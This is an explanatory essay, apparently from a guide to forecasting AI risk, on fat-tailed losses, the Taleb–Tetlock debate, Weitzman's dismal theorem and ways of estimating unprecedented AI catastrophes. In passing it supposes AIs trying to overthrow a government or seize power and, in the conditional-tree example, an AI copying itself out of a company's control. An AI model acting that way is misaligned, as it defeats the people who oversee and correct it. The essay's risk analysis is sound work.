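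People can make the same mistake with a warning about risk. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned that out-of-control AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He was describing an early possibility that he takes seriously. If 2027 passes without an attempt, that will be some evidence against his view, but he didn't predict that an attempt would happen by then.

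Ord suspects that much of the argument about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both claims are true on Ord's own distribution.

A forecaster who wants readers to see the whole distribution can publish three dates with their probabilities. For the lognormal example, she could give a one-in-ten chance of such AI by November 2027, an even chance by the end of 2030, and a one-in-ten chance that it arrives after August 2045.

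## Weighing harms whose size has no clear upper limit

Our forecaster has a distribution for when AI might outdo human experts, and she needs another for how much harm it could do. In her timelines, the mean wait was about twice the median because of the long tail of late dates. The distribution of losses can be much more lopsided, and its mean can be infinite.

### The same 1%, very different losses

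The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. If *L* is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*L*/*x*)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Doubling the size of the loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to 25% of its previous value if α is 2, but only to 47% if α is 1.1.

The average loss is α*L*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. Dividing losses into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, shows why. When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the band below it, so the total stays finite. When α is 1, the losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below and a tenth as likely, so every band adds the same amount. Because there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite.

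Suppose two forecasters study different hazards. Each gives a 1% chance to a loss above some threshold *K* next year, and each is right. Over many years of such forecasts, they can expect the same Brier score. But α is 2 for the first hazard and 1.1 for the second. The average size of a loss that exceeds *K* is α*K*/(α − 1), or 2*K* for the first hazard and 11*K* for the second. If *K* is $10 billion, such losses cost an average of $200 million a year for the first hazard and $1.1 billion for the second.

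Forecasters would be slow to learn the difference from experience. The median loss beyond *K* is 1.4*K* for the first hazard and 1.9*K* for the second, so typical disasters are similar in size. For the second hazard, 93% of losses beyond *K* are smaller than the 11*K* average, and there is a nearly even chance that none of the first ten will reach it.

### Right about the event, wrong about its size

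In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock distinguished yes/no predictions from real-world exposures, where the result depends on how large an event turns out to be. They warned that people often confuse the two, and that using yes/no bets to insure against open-ended losses can be disastrous.

The First World War is a good example. Taleb points out in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that a few observers saw the great powers might fight, but almost nobody expected the war to kill twenty million people.

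Taleb also calculates how much a small error can change the expected loss. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, with an α of about 1.23. The chance of a loss above 24.2 is then 2%. If α is really 1.01, that chance doubles to 4%, but the expected loss from such events is 37 times as large, because the average loss beyond the threshold also rises from about 5 times the threshold to 101 times. If the events had become twice as frequent with the same α, the expected loss would only have doubled.

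Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, extends the argument with the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. This can be sensible. If, to use invented figures, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it falls 2.3% on average.

In another of his examples, a fund earns 1 − *x*² each day, where *x* is the size of that day's price move, and its managers predict that the average move over a week will be below 1. If the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. If prices stay still for six days and then move by 5, the average is again 0.71, so the managers' prediction is still correct, but the fund loses 18.

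Taleb uses the same distinction to defend people who seem to exaggerate rare dangers. With an α of 1.16, the average loss beyond a high threshold is more than seven times the threshold. Somebody who prepares for a 1% risk as if it were a 7% risk may therefore be allowing for the size of the potential loss. That is a good defence of her preparations, but 7% would still be the wrong answer to a survey question about the probability.

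### Pandemics and the quarrel over forecasting

The argument became heated during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) had used data from the past 2,500 years to show that deaths from pandemics have an extremely fat tail. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that the estimated α is below 1. It was a reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained early in the pandemic that governments were acting without reliable data.

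They replied that waiting for more data wouldn't have helped much. When α is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate. Even with an α of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They recommend studying the shape of the tail instead, as Dutch engineers do when they design dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones.

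Taleb and colleagues also explain how uncertainty about growth can produce a fat tail. Something that grows at a rate *r* for *t* years ends up e^(*rt*) times as large. Suppose *r* is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which high rates are rare but have no upper limit. The chance of growing more than *x*-fold is then *x*^(−1/(*mt*)), which is a Pareto tail with an α of 1/(*mt*). If *m* is 0.5, α is 2 after one year and 1 after two, at which point the average is infinite.

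The same effect appears in a milder form in forecasts of AI capabilities. The forecaster's range for METR's 80% time horizon in December 2027 was roughly 40 to 155 hours. METR's central doubling time gives about 75 hours, but the average of the two ends is 97, because an error towards faster growth adds more hours than an equal error towards slower growth takes away. A forecaster who uses only the central growth rate will put the average too low. Whether the average is finite depends on how likely she thinks very fast growth is, which can't be determined from past data.

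In passing, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They objected to assessing extreme risks with sports-like tournaments instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events.

### Tetlock's answer

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that tournaments were never meant for that purpose. US intelligence agencies had paid for them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and experts chose questions with a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (more accurate) than those of its rivals and the official control group.

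They argue that good probabilities and preparation for catastrophe complement each other, because any alarm involves a trade-off between missed disasters and false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats have to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting means fewer false alarms for the same share of threats caught, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms they will tolerate.

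Tetlock and colleagues also ask how Taleb would decide which catastrophes to take seriously. Taleb and his co-authors admit that some claims about risk are frivolous, and they limit their precautions to harms that multiply and threaten a whole system. But people can imagine harms of that kind from genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who dismisses one of these scenarios and acts on another has made a judgement about probability, even without writing down a number.

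They concede that superforecasters' advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. For extreme risks, they suggest asking forecasters for a whole distribution and using a different scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score. Under this rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, someone who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and someone who said 0.01% gets 9.2. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00.

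### The 2023 reply, and who was right

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the peace offer. They split the expected loss from events beyond a threshold *K* into two terms:

expected loss = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + the area under P(*X* > *x*) from *K* upwards

The expected harm from events above a given threshold is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of crossing the threshold times the threshold itself. The second is the same probability times the average amount by which harm exceeds the threshold when it is crossed. A yes/no forecast of whether harm will cross the threshold gives only the first term. If the harm has a Pareto tail with exponent α, the second term is 1/(α − 1) times the first, so the two are equal when α is 2, and the second is ten times as large when α is 1.1.

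A related result goes from a probability to a size. A planner might ask how large a loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded. For a Pareto tail the answer is *L* × 0.01^(−1/α), so if the true probability is half of what she thought, she has to multiply the size by 2^(1/α), which is 1.4 when α is 2 and 4 when α is 0.5. If the true probability could be arbitrarily close to zero, a small error in it can correspond to an error of any size in the loss.

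The mathematics shows that a good record on yes/no questions doesn't mean a forecaster can judge the size of disasters. Tetlock and colleagues never claimed that it did. But Taleb and colleagues go too far when they say that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. If α stays fixed at a value above 1, the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Tetlock's example is a president whose estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings. Unless the briefings also suggest that a pandemic would be milder, the expected loss rises tenfold.

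Taleb and colleagues make a better point about small refinements when they ask what anybody would do differently on learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea is 17% rather than 15%. When a harm has a fat tail, a forecaster would usually do better to work on estimating how bad it could get than on refining its probability this finely.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found that fat tails can also undermine cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change may have made everybody much poorer.

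Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In Weitzman's model, the extra unit's value is *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, which he considers plausible, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and we know the curve's width, the average value of the extra unit is finite.

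But we have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Weitzman allows for every possible width, including very large ones, and averages over them. The resulting distribution looks almost the same in the middle but has a much fatter tail. The probability that the logarithm of consumption falls by *y* now shrinks only as a power of *y*, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, as e^(η*y*).

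The value grows exponentially, so it eventually outpaces the fall in probability. If η is 2 and the probability shrinks as 1/*y*¹⁰, the value multiplied by the probability is about 0.002 when *y* is 5, 0.05 when it is 10, and 23,000 when it is 20. More data raises the power above 10 and delays this growth, but no finite amount prevents it. The average is therefore infinite, and people today should apparently give up almost everything they have for a little more security in the future.

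The infinity in this example comes from levels of consumption at which everybody would already have starved. When *y* is 20, for instance, consumption is two billionths of its present level. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption and treats anything below it as death. He ties the minimum to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilization. If they value civilization at 100 times annual consumption per person, roughly the value they put on their own lives, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 100 times as much as at 1%.

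Under the dismal theorem, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value people place on civilization does. The result is finite for any particular value of civilization, but it may depend heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't apply to a wide range of uncertain scenarios. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

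He criticizes the assumption that consumption becomes infinitely valuable as it approaches zero. This assumption implies that we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but nobody behaves like that or thinks they should.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that a sample is almost our only source of knowledge about the width of the distribution, since climate scientists know a good deal of physics. From 400,000 years of ice-core data, he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is very unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C. With a limit like that, the expected harm is no longer infinite.

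Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A limit replaces infinity with a large number, but that number depends on where the analyst puts the limit, and she may have little basis for choosing. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) shows how much can depend on such choices by fitting a Pareto tail and a bell curve to the same two estimates for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

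| Warming of at least | Pareto tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

Two people who used these curves would agree about ordinary outcomes, but their estimates for the catastrophic one would differ by a factor of 20,000. A survey limited to 4.5°C would show no disagreement between them.

Nordhaus also looked for very fat tails in economic history. He collected the falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. In his simplified version of the theorem, the average value of an extra unit is finite as long as this exponent is larger than η, so it is finite for both estimates if η is 2. (Nordhaus overstates the margin by one because he states his condition for one kind of exponent and applies it to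 another.) The estimate for the worst disasters is only slightly above 2, and its standard error is 0.75, which he admits is an underestimate. The disasters were also national, so a country could still trade with its neighbours and get help from them.

His most useful objection for a forecaster is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. The case for a policy depends on how much of the tail it would remove. If we can't stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on stopping asteroids, however much harm they would do.

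Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of the dismal theorem. But he thought other dangers deserved attention, including "robotic enslavement".

### What changes when the harm comes from AI

The harm of an AI disaster, measured in deaths, has an upper limit of about 8 billion. Suppose a disaster has killed at least 1 million people and the death toll above that follows a Pareto tail, cut off at that limit.

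| α | Average deaths with no limit | Average deaths with the limit | Chance that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2 million | 1 in 64 million |
| 1.1 | 11 million | 6.9 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 178 million | 1 in 89 |

The limit removes the infinities, and with them the argument that the average is meaningless. Taleb prefers to treat a remote limit as if it didn't exist. This makes sense for someone working from a sample of past disasters, because none of them will have come near the limit. But a forecaster calculating an average should include it.

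But the limit depends on what the forecaster counts. If human extinction also prevents the lives of future generations, she might count it as a loss of 8 trillion lives instead of 8 billion. With an α of 1, this raises the average loss from 10 million lives to about 1 billion without changing any probability. Weitzman had the same difficulty with the value of civilization, so his warning still applies even though the average is no longer infinite. A forecaster who reports an average loss from AI should also report how she counted extinction.

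The larger problem is that nobody knows α for AI. Cirillo and Taleb had 2,500 years of pandemic data, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. The average in the table rises 89-fold when α falls from 2 to 0.5.

More data on small accidents might not help much, because a Pareto tail is useful only if small and large disasters have similar causes. A factory robot that injures a worker has little in common with an AI that tries to seize power, so forecasters would learn almost nothing about AI power grabs from a thousand records of factory injuries.

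Without data, a forecaster can still ask whether a harm is likely to multiply, the condition Taleb and colleagues set for their precautions. A faulty robot usually injures only the people near it. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use could affect all of them on the same day, and an AI that can copy itself could spread much as a disease does. These are reasons to expect a fat tail, but they aren't enough to estimate how fat it is.

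A forecaster also has to consider an AI's capability separately from the damage it does. Weitzman criticised a standard climate model in which 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19%. With such mild damage, even a fat tail of temperatures hardly affects the results. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a real chance of extremely capable AI still has to estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much worse the catastrophe would be if the AI were more capable.

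### Fat tails of benefits

Uncertainty about growth can produce enormous gains as well as enormous losses. If AI speeds up medical research by an unknown amount, a small chance of a very large speed-up could account for most of the expected benefit. Taleb similarly argues that a venture capital investment can be good even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

Weitzman's way of valuing consumption gives a strong reason to worry more about the losses. If η is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the total value of consuming *C* is −1/*C*, so today's level has a value of −1. Infinite wealth would raise that value to 0 and halving consumption would lower it to −2, so the gain and the loss are the same size. On this view, we should refuse a gamble with a 49% chance of unlimited wealth and a 51% chance of halving everyone's consumption.

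This reasoning applies to wealth but doesn't carry over easily to lives. If AI research could prevent 10 million deaths from disease, those lives count as much as 10 million lives lost in an AI disaster. A forecaster who gives the harms a fat tail but represents the benefits by a single best guess biases the comparison toward finding that the harms are larger.

Taleb and colleagues would still ask for "evidence of no harm" before accepting a risk to everyone's survival. Their best reason is that a society can recover from a missed benefit but not from extinction. That is a good argument for delaying a dangerous project when the benefits can wait. It is weaker when people would die because of the delay, and it doesn't help decide which projects are dangerous enough to delay. That decision still depends on Tetlock's question about probability.

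### Asking about several sizes of disaster

The forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by replacing one yes/no question with several, all with the same deadline and each about a larger loss. Suppose these are her answers (the figures are invented):

| Deaths in an AI disaster by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 8% |
| More than 100,000 | 2% |
| More than 10 million | 0.6% |
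| More than 1 billion | 0.3% |

On its own, her answer of 8% to the first question would allow an average of anywhere from 80 deaths, if every such disaster killed just over 1,000 people, to 640 million, if every one killed everybody. Her four answers together narrow the range to between 3 million and 27 million. She can calculate both figures without choosing an α. The lower one assumes that each disaster only just passes its threshold, and the upper one assumes that it almost reaches the next.

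Taleb objects that reproducing an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes/no bets. This is true if the loss has no limit, but if it has one, as deaths do, four questions are enough to put the average within a factor of nine.

She can also use the answers to check her reasoning. Dividing each probability by the one above it gives the chance that a disaster that passes one threshold also passes the next. She has implied that a quarter of the disasters that kill more than 1,000 people kill more than 100,000, and that half of those that kill more than 10 million kill more than a billion. The second fraction is hard to defend if she is thinking of accidents, but it makes more sense if she expects a disaster that large to come from an AI trying to take control. If so, she should estimate that risk separately instead of extending a curve from smaller accidents.

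Nearly all of the 3 million comes from the last row, where she has the least evidence and where, as Tetlock and colleagues concede, forecasting skill may make little difference. She can't expect to find out whether 0.3% was right. But she is more likely to learn from her forecasts for the smaller thresholds, and a disaster that passed one of them would be a reason to revise her other forecasts.

The wording of the thresholds also matters. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for a smaller and a larger AI disaster can't go on one curve, because they have different deadlines and the one for the smaller disaster combines deaths with money. To estimate how fat the tail is, forecasters should ask about deaths and dollars separately, changing only the size of the threshold from one question to the next.

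## Estimating scenarios that have no precedent

Our forecaster has given a 0.3% chance to an AI disaster that kills more than a billion people. Nothing like it has ever happened, so she had no record to base that figure on. Other people's estimates don't settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with experts' estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book on prediction features in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), takes the spread of such numbers as a sign that "we are clueless".

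### The case against using these numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this complaint most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They asked how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction to someone who doubted it. The forecaster could cite similar past cases, derive the figure from a model they both accept, or ask the doubter to trust her judgement.

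Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which set of drivers they use, which is good enough for their purposes. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

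Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

Forecasters must then rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer. They don't think a good record on other questions helps much. We wouldn't believe someone who had called many elections correctly if she announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

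They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Officials can also read the numbers differently from experts. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher at an AI company who says 10% may mean little more than that she is very uncertain, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

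A reader of the essay asked whether the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In the essay, they answer this sort of objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle concerns what governments may do, and it gives a forecaster no reason to lower her estimate.

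### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people make claims about the future whether or not they attach numbers to them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk was "negligible", and "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one than a number.

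Her best example of a useful estimate without a model is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 and February 2022, headlines still said that Russia wouldn't invade, or probably wouldn't. The Metaculus crowd put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before it happened. This is good evidence that a crowd can learn from scattered news, but weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded one another many times and the question resolved within weeks.

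Hickman also argues that stating beliefs as numbers makes it clearer what would change people's minds. She imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, and now raises her estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worrier had given the attack an 80% chance, and raises his estimate only to 10.2%.

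The sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would leave the risk of extinction at one in a thousand, then the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times her initial estimate. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said that the risk was "very low" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

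In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction that narrows the dispute. They object only to estimates of existential risk from AI, and they address the objection to the officials who receive those estimates. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

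In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that officials choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. This is sensible advice, but they also accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted if the justification is strong enough. It is hard to see how an official could judge that without some idea of how likely the harm is.

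### Multiplying steps

Forecasters often break an unprecedented event into steps. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

This calculation is correct only if each 60% assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People tend to forget this and judge each step separately. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 30% chance. Someone who considers any one step on its own will correctly answer 60%. But the chance of all five is:

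½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = 0.30

The probability is almost four times 7.8%, because every step depends on how hard AI is to control, which is unknown. If the first three steps go wrong, AI is probably hard to control, so the other two will probably go wrong as well.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. With three independent routes, each with a 7.8% chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 21.6%. Forecasters can also get opposite answers from the same figures. Someone who thinks humanity will survive only if five things go right, each with a 60% chance, will put the chance of survival at 7.8% and of catastrophe at 92.2%.

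In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone who has no idea how reliable the layers are should think destruction more likely than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related.

### Which average to use

Bates's 2022 contest essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, examines what happens when forecasters are unsure of every step in a chain. It uses a six-step chain from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose own figures gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities, assuming somebody builds AGI.

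| Step, assuming the steps above it | Group's figure |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than attractive AI without them | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations in which it can do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% |
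| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 18.7%. Bates objects that this hides how much people disagree. One very low answer makes the product low, and a very high answer to another step can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. To account for this, Bates picked one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

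The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds from 5,000 results, calculated by multiplying the odds together and taking the 5,000th root. The ordinary average of the same results is about 9.7%, six times as high.

A forecaster should use the ordinary average, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% chance or a 90% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%, and the ordinary average is 25%. If she faced many such situations, a quarter of them would end in catastrophe, so of the three figures, only 25% would let her bet without expecting to lose. She would also get 25% by putting 50% on each step and multiplying, so being unsure about the steps hasn't lowered her probability.

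(Why, then, is 9.7% lower than 18.7%? The group's figure for each step was itself a geometric mean of odds, which comes out higher than an ordinary average when most of the answers are high.)

Bates's defence is that any single number misleads, because an average may not match any actual case. This is a good point about planning, since if the risk is either 1% or 81%, finding out which may be very useful, and the best plan for one may be useless for the other. But it doesn't make 1.6% a better probability than 9.7%.

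Another problem with picking each answer from a different person is that it can lower the average forecast. Consider an optimist who gives each of six steps a 10% chance and a pessimist who gives each a 90% chance. The optimist's overall risk is one in a million and the pessimist's is 53%, so their average forecast is 27%. If we shuffle their answers as Bates did, the average falls to 1.6%. Shuffling treats views about the steps as unrelated, but somebody who expects AI to be hard to build safely may well expect it to be hard to stop.

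### Question trees

Our forecaster has already listed precursors of AI taking over research, and she can do the same for a catastrophe. This time she writes down the probability of each precursor, and the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Forecasters call this a conditional tree because each answer can branch into further questions.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the experts' 2% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and considers two events that could happen by 2030 (the other figures in this example are invented).

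| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself out of a company's control and stays at large for a month | 10% | 8% | 1.3% | 1.2 points |
| AI reaches an 80% time horizon of one month | 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.4 points |

As before, each row has to average back to the starting figure. Checking this would have revealed the sceptic's mistake in Hickman's example. The last column shows that the escape is the better event to watch for, even though it probably won't happen. She can use a tree like this to see which news should change the 2% estimate, but not to check whether the estimate was right to begin with.

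Scenario trees quickly become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes one project with 14 uncertain features of the future, such as who leads in AI and how fast it improves. These features had 47 possible values in total, which can combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers used expert surveys to reduce these combinations to four typical scenarios, but the scenarios could then be no more accurate than the experts' predictions. Another project mapped how 26 such features affect one another and the risk of catastrophe. Convergence Analysis considers that approach fragile because a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture something so complex and new.

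Forecasters can also easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. Governments are more likely to impose emergency controls on AI if it is already behaving dangerously. A forecaster might therefore correctly assign a higher risk of catastrophe to futures with emergency controls than to those without, even if the controls make everyone safer. For asteroids, she could avoid this problem by estimating the risk if nobody intervenes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business.

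AI systems now answer conditional questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard where several leading models estimate catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The best models are close to superforecasters on ordinary questions. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested conditional questions around November 2025, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them.

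### Stories for underwriters

Chains and trees contain only events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add more. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. People who learn only from the past tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, so the paper calls for institutions to keep imagining new disasters and estimating them.

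Insurers in the United States already estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened. A government programme asked each insurer how much it would have to pay if a car bomb carrying 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The programme specified the wind speed and which neighbourhoods the dust would reach.

Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a cycle:

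1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then writes another story.

They want different people to write the stories and estimate their likelihood, which should stop writers from judging the plausibility of their own plots. They also want the stories to include decisions that could have prevented the disaster, so that readers learn where to intervene.

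The method should be better at estimating damage than probability. An insurer knows what it has insured in central Atlanta, so it can work out what it would lose if the area were contaminated. It has no comparable information about how often terrorists will try to do this, and the government programme asked only for losses. With AI, underwriters would often lack both kinds of information, but unlike someone who gives only a "10% chance of doom", they would still have to describe the damage in detail.

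Adding up the stories is harder. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero, so underwriters need the chance of any attack of roughly that kind. If they gave each story a token 0.1%, an agency could bring the total to 50% just by writing 500 separate stories. Underwriters would do better to estimate the chance of the whole category first and then divide it among the stories.

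### How detail persuades

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, because the detailed version is only one of the ways the general version could happen. If there is a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe would begin with an attack on a power grid, then the chance of an AI catastrophe that begins that way is 0.2%.

Readers often find a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend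 relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension, although the first probability covers every case counted in the second.

We tend to judge how likely a scenario is by how easily we can picture it and how well one event leads to the next. Adding detail can improve both, which is a reason to be careful with detailed scenarios, including month-by-month accounts of an intelligence explosion. But a story can also help a forecaster notice a real route to disaster that she had missed, in which case her old estimate was too low and she should raise it.

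A forecaster can check whether a story has shown her a new route to an outcome or has only entertained her by estimating the probability of the general outcome before and after reading it. If her estimate goes up, she should be able to name the route she had overlooked. If she can't, the increase probably came from enjoying the story.

### Checking a small probability

Suppose one forecaster consistently says 1% where another says 3%. We need many questions to find out who is right. Even with 240 independent questions, we should expect 2.4 events if the true chance is 1% and 7.2 if it is 3%, a difference that luck can easily obscure.

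The usual approximation gives the number of questions we need as:

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 236

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a probability of 1% to one in twenty, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true probability of 3%. An exact calculation would require slightly more questions. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes about ten times as many, or 2,400.

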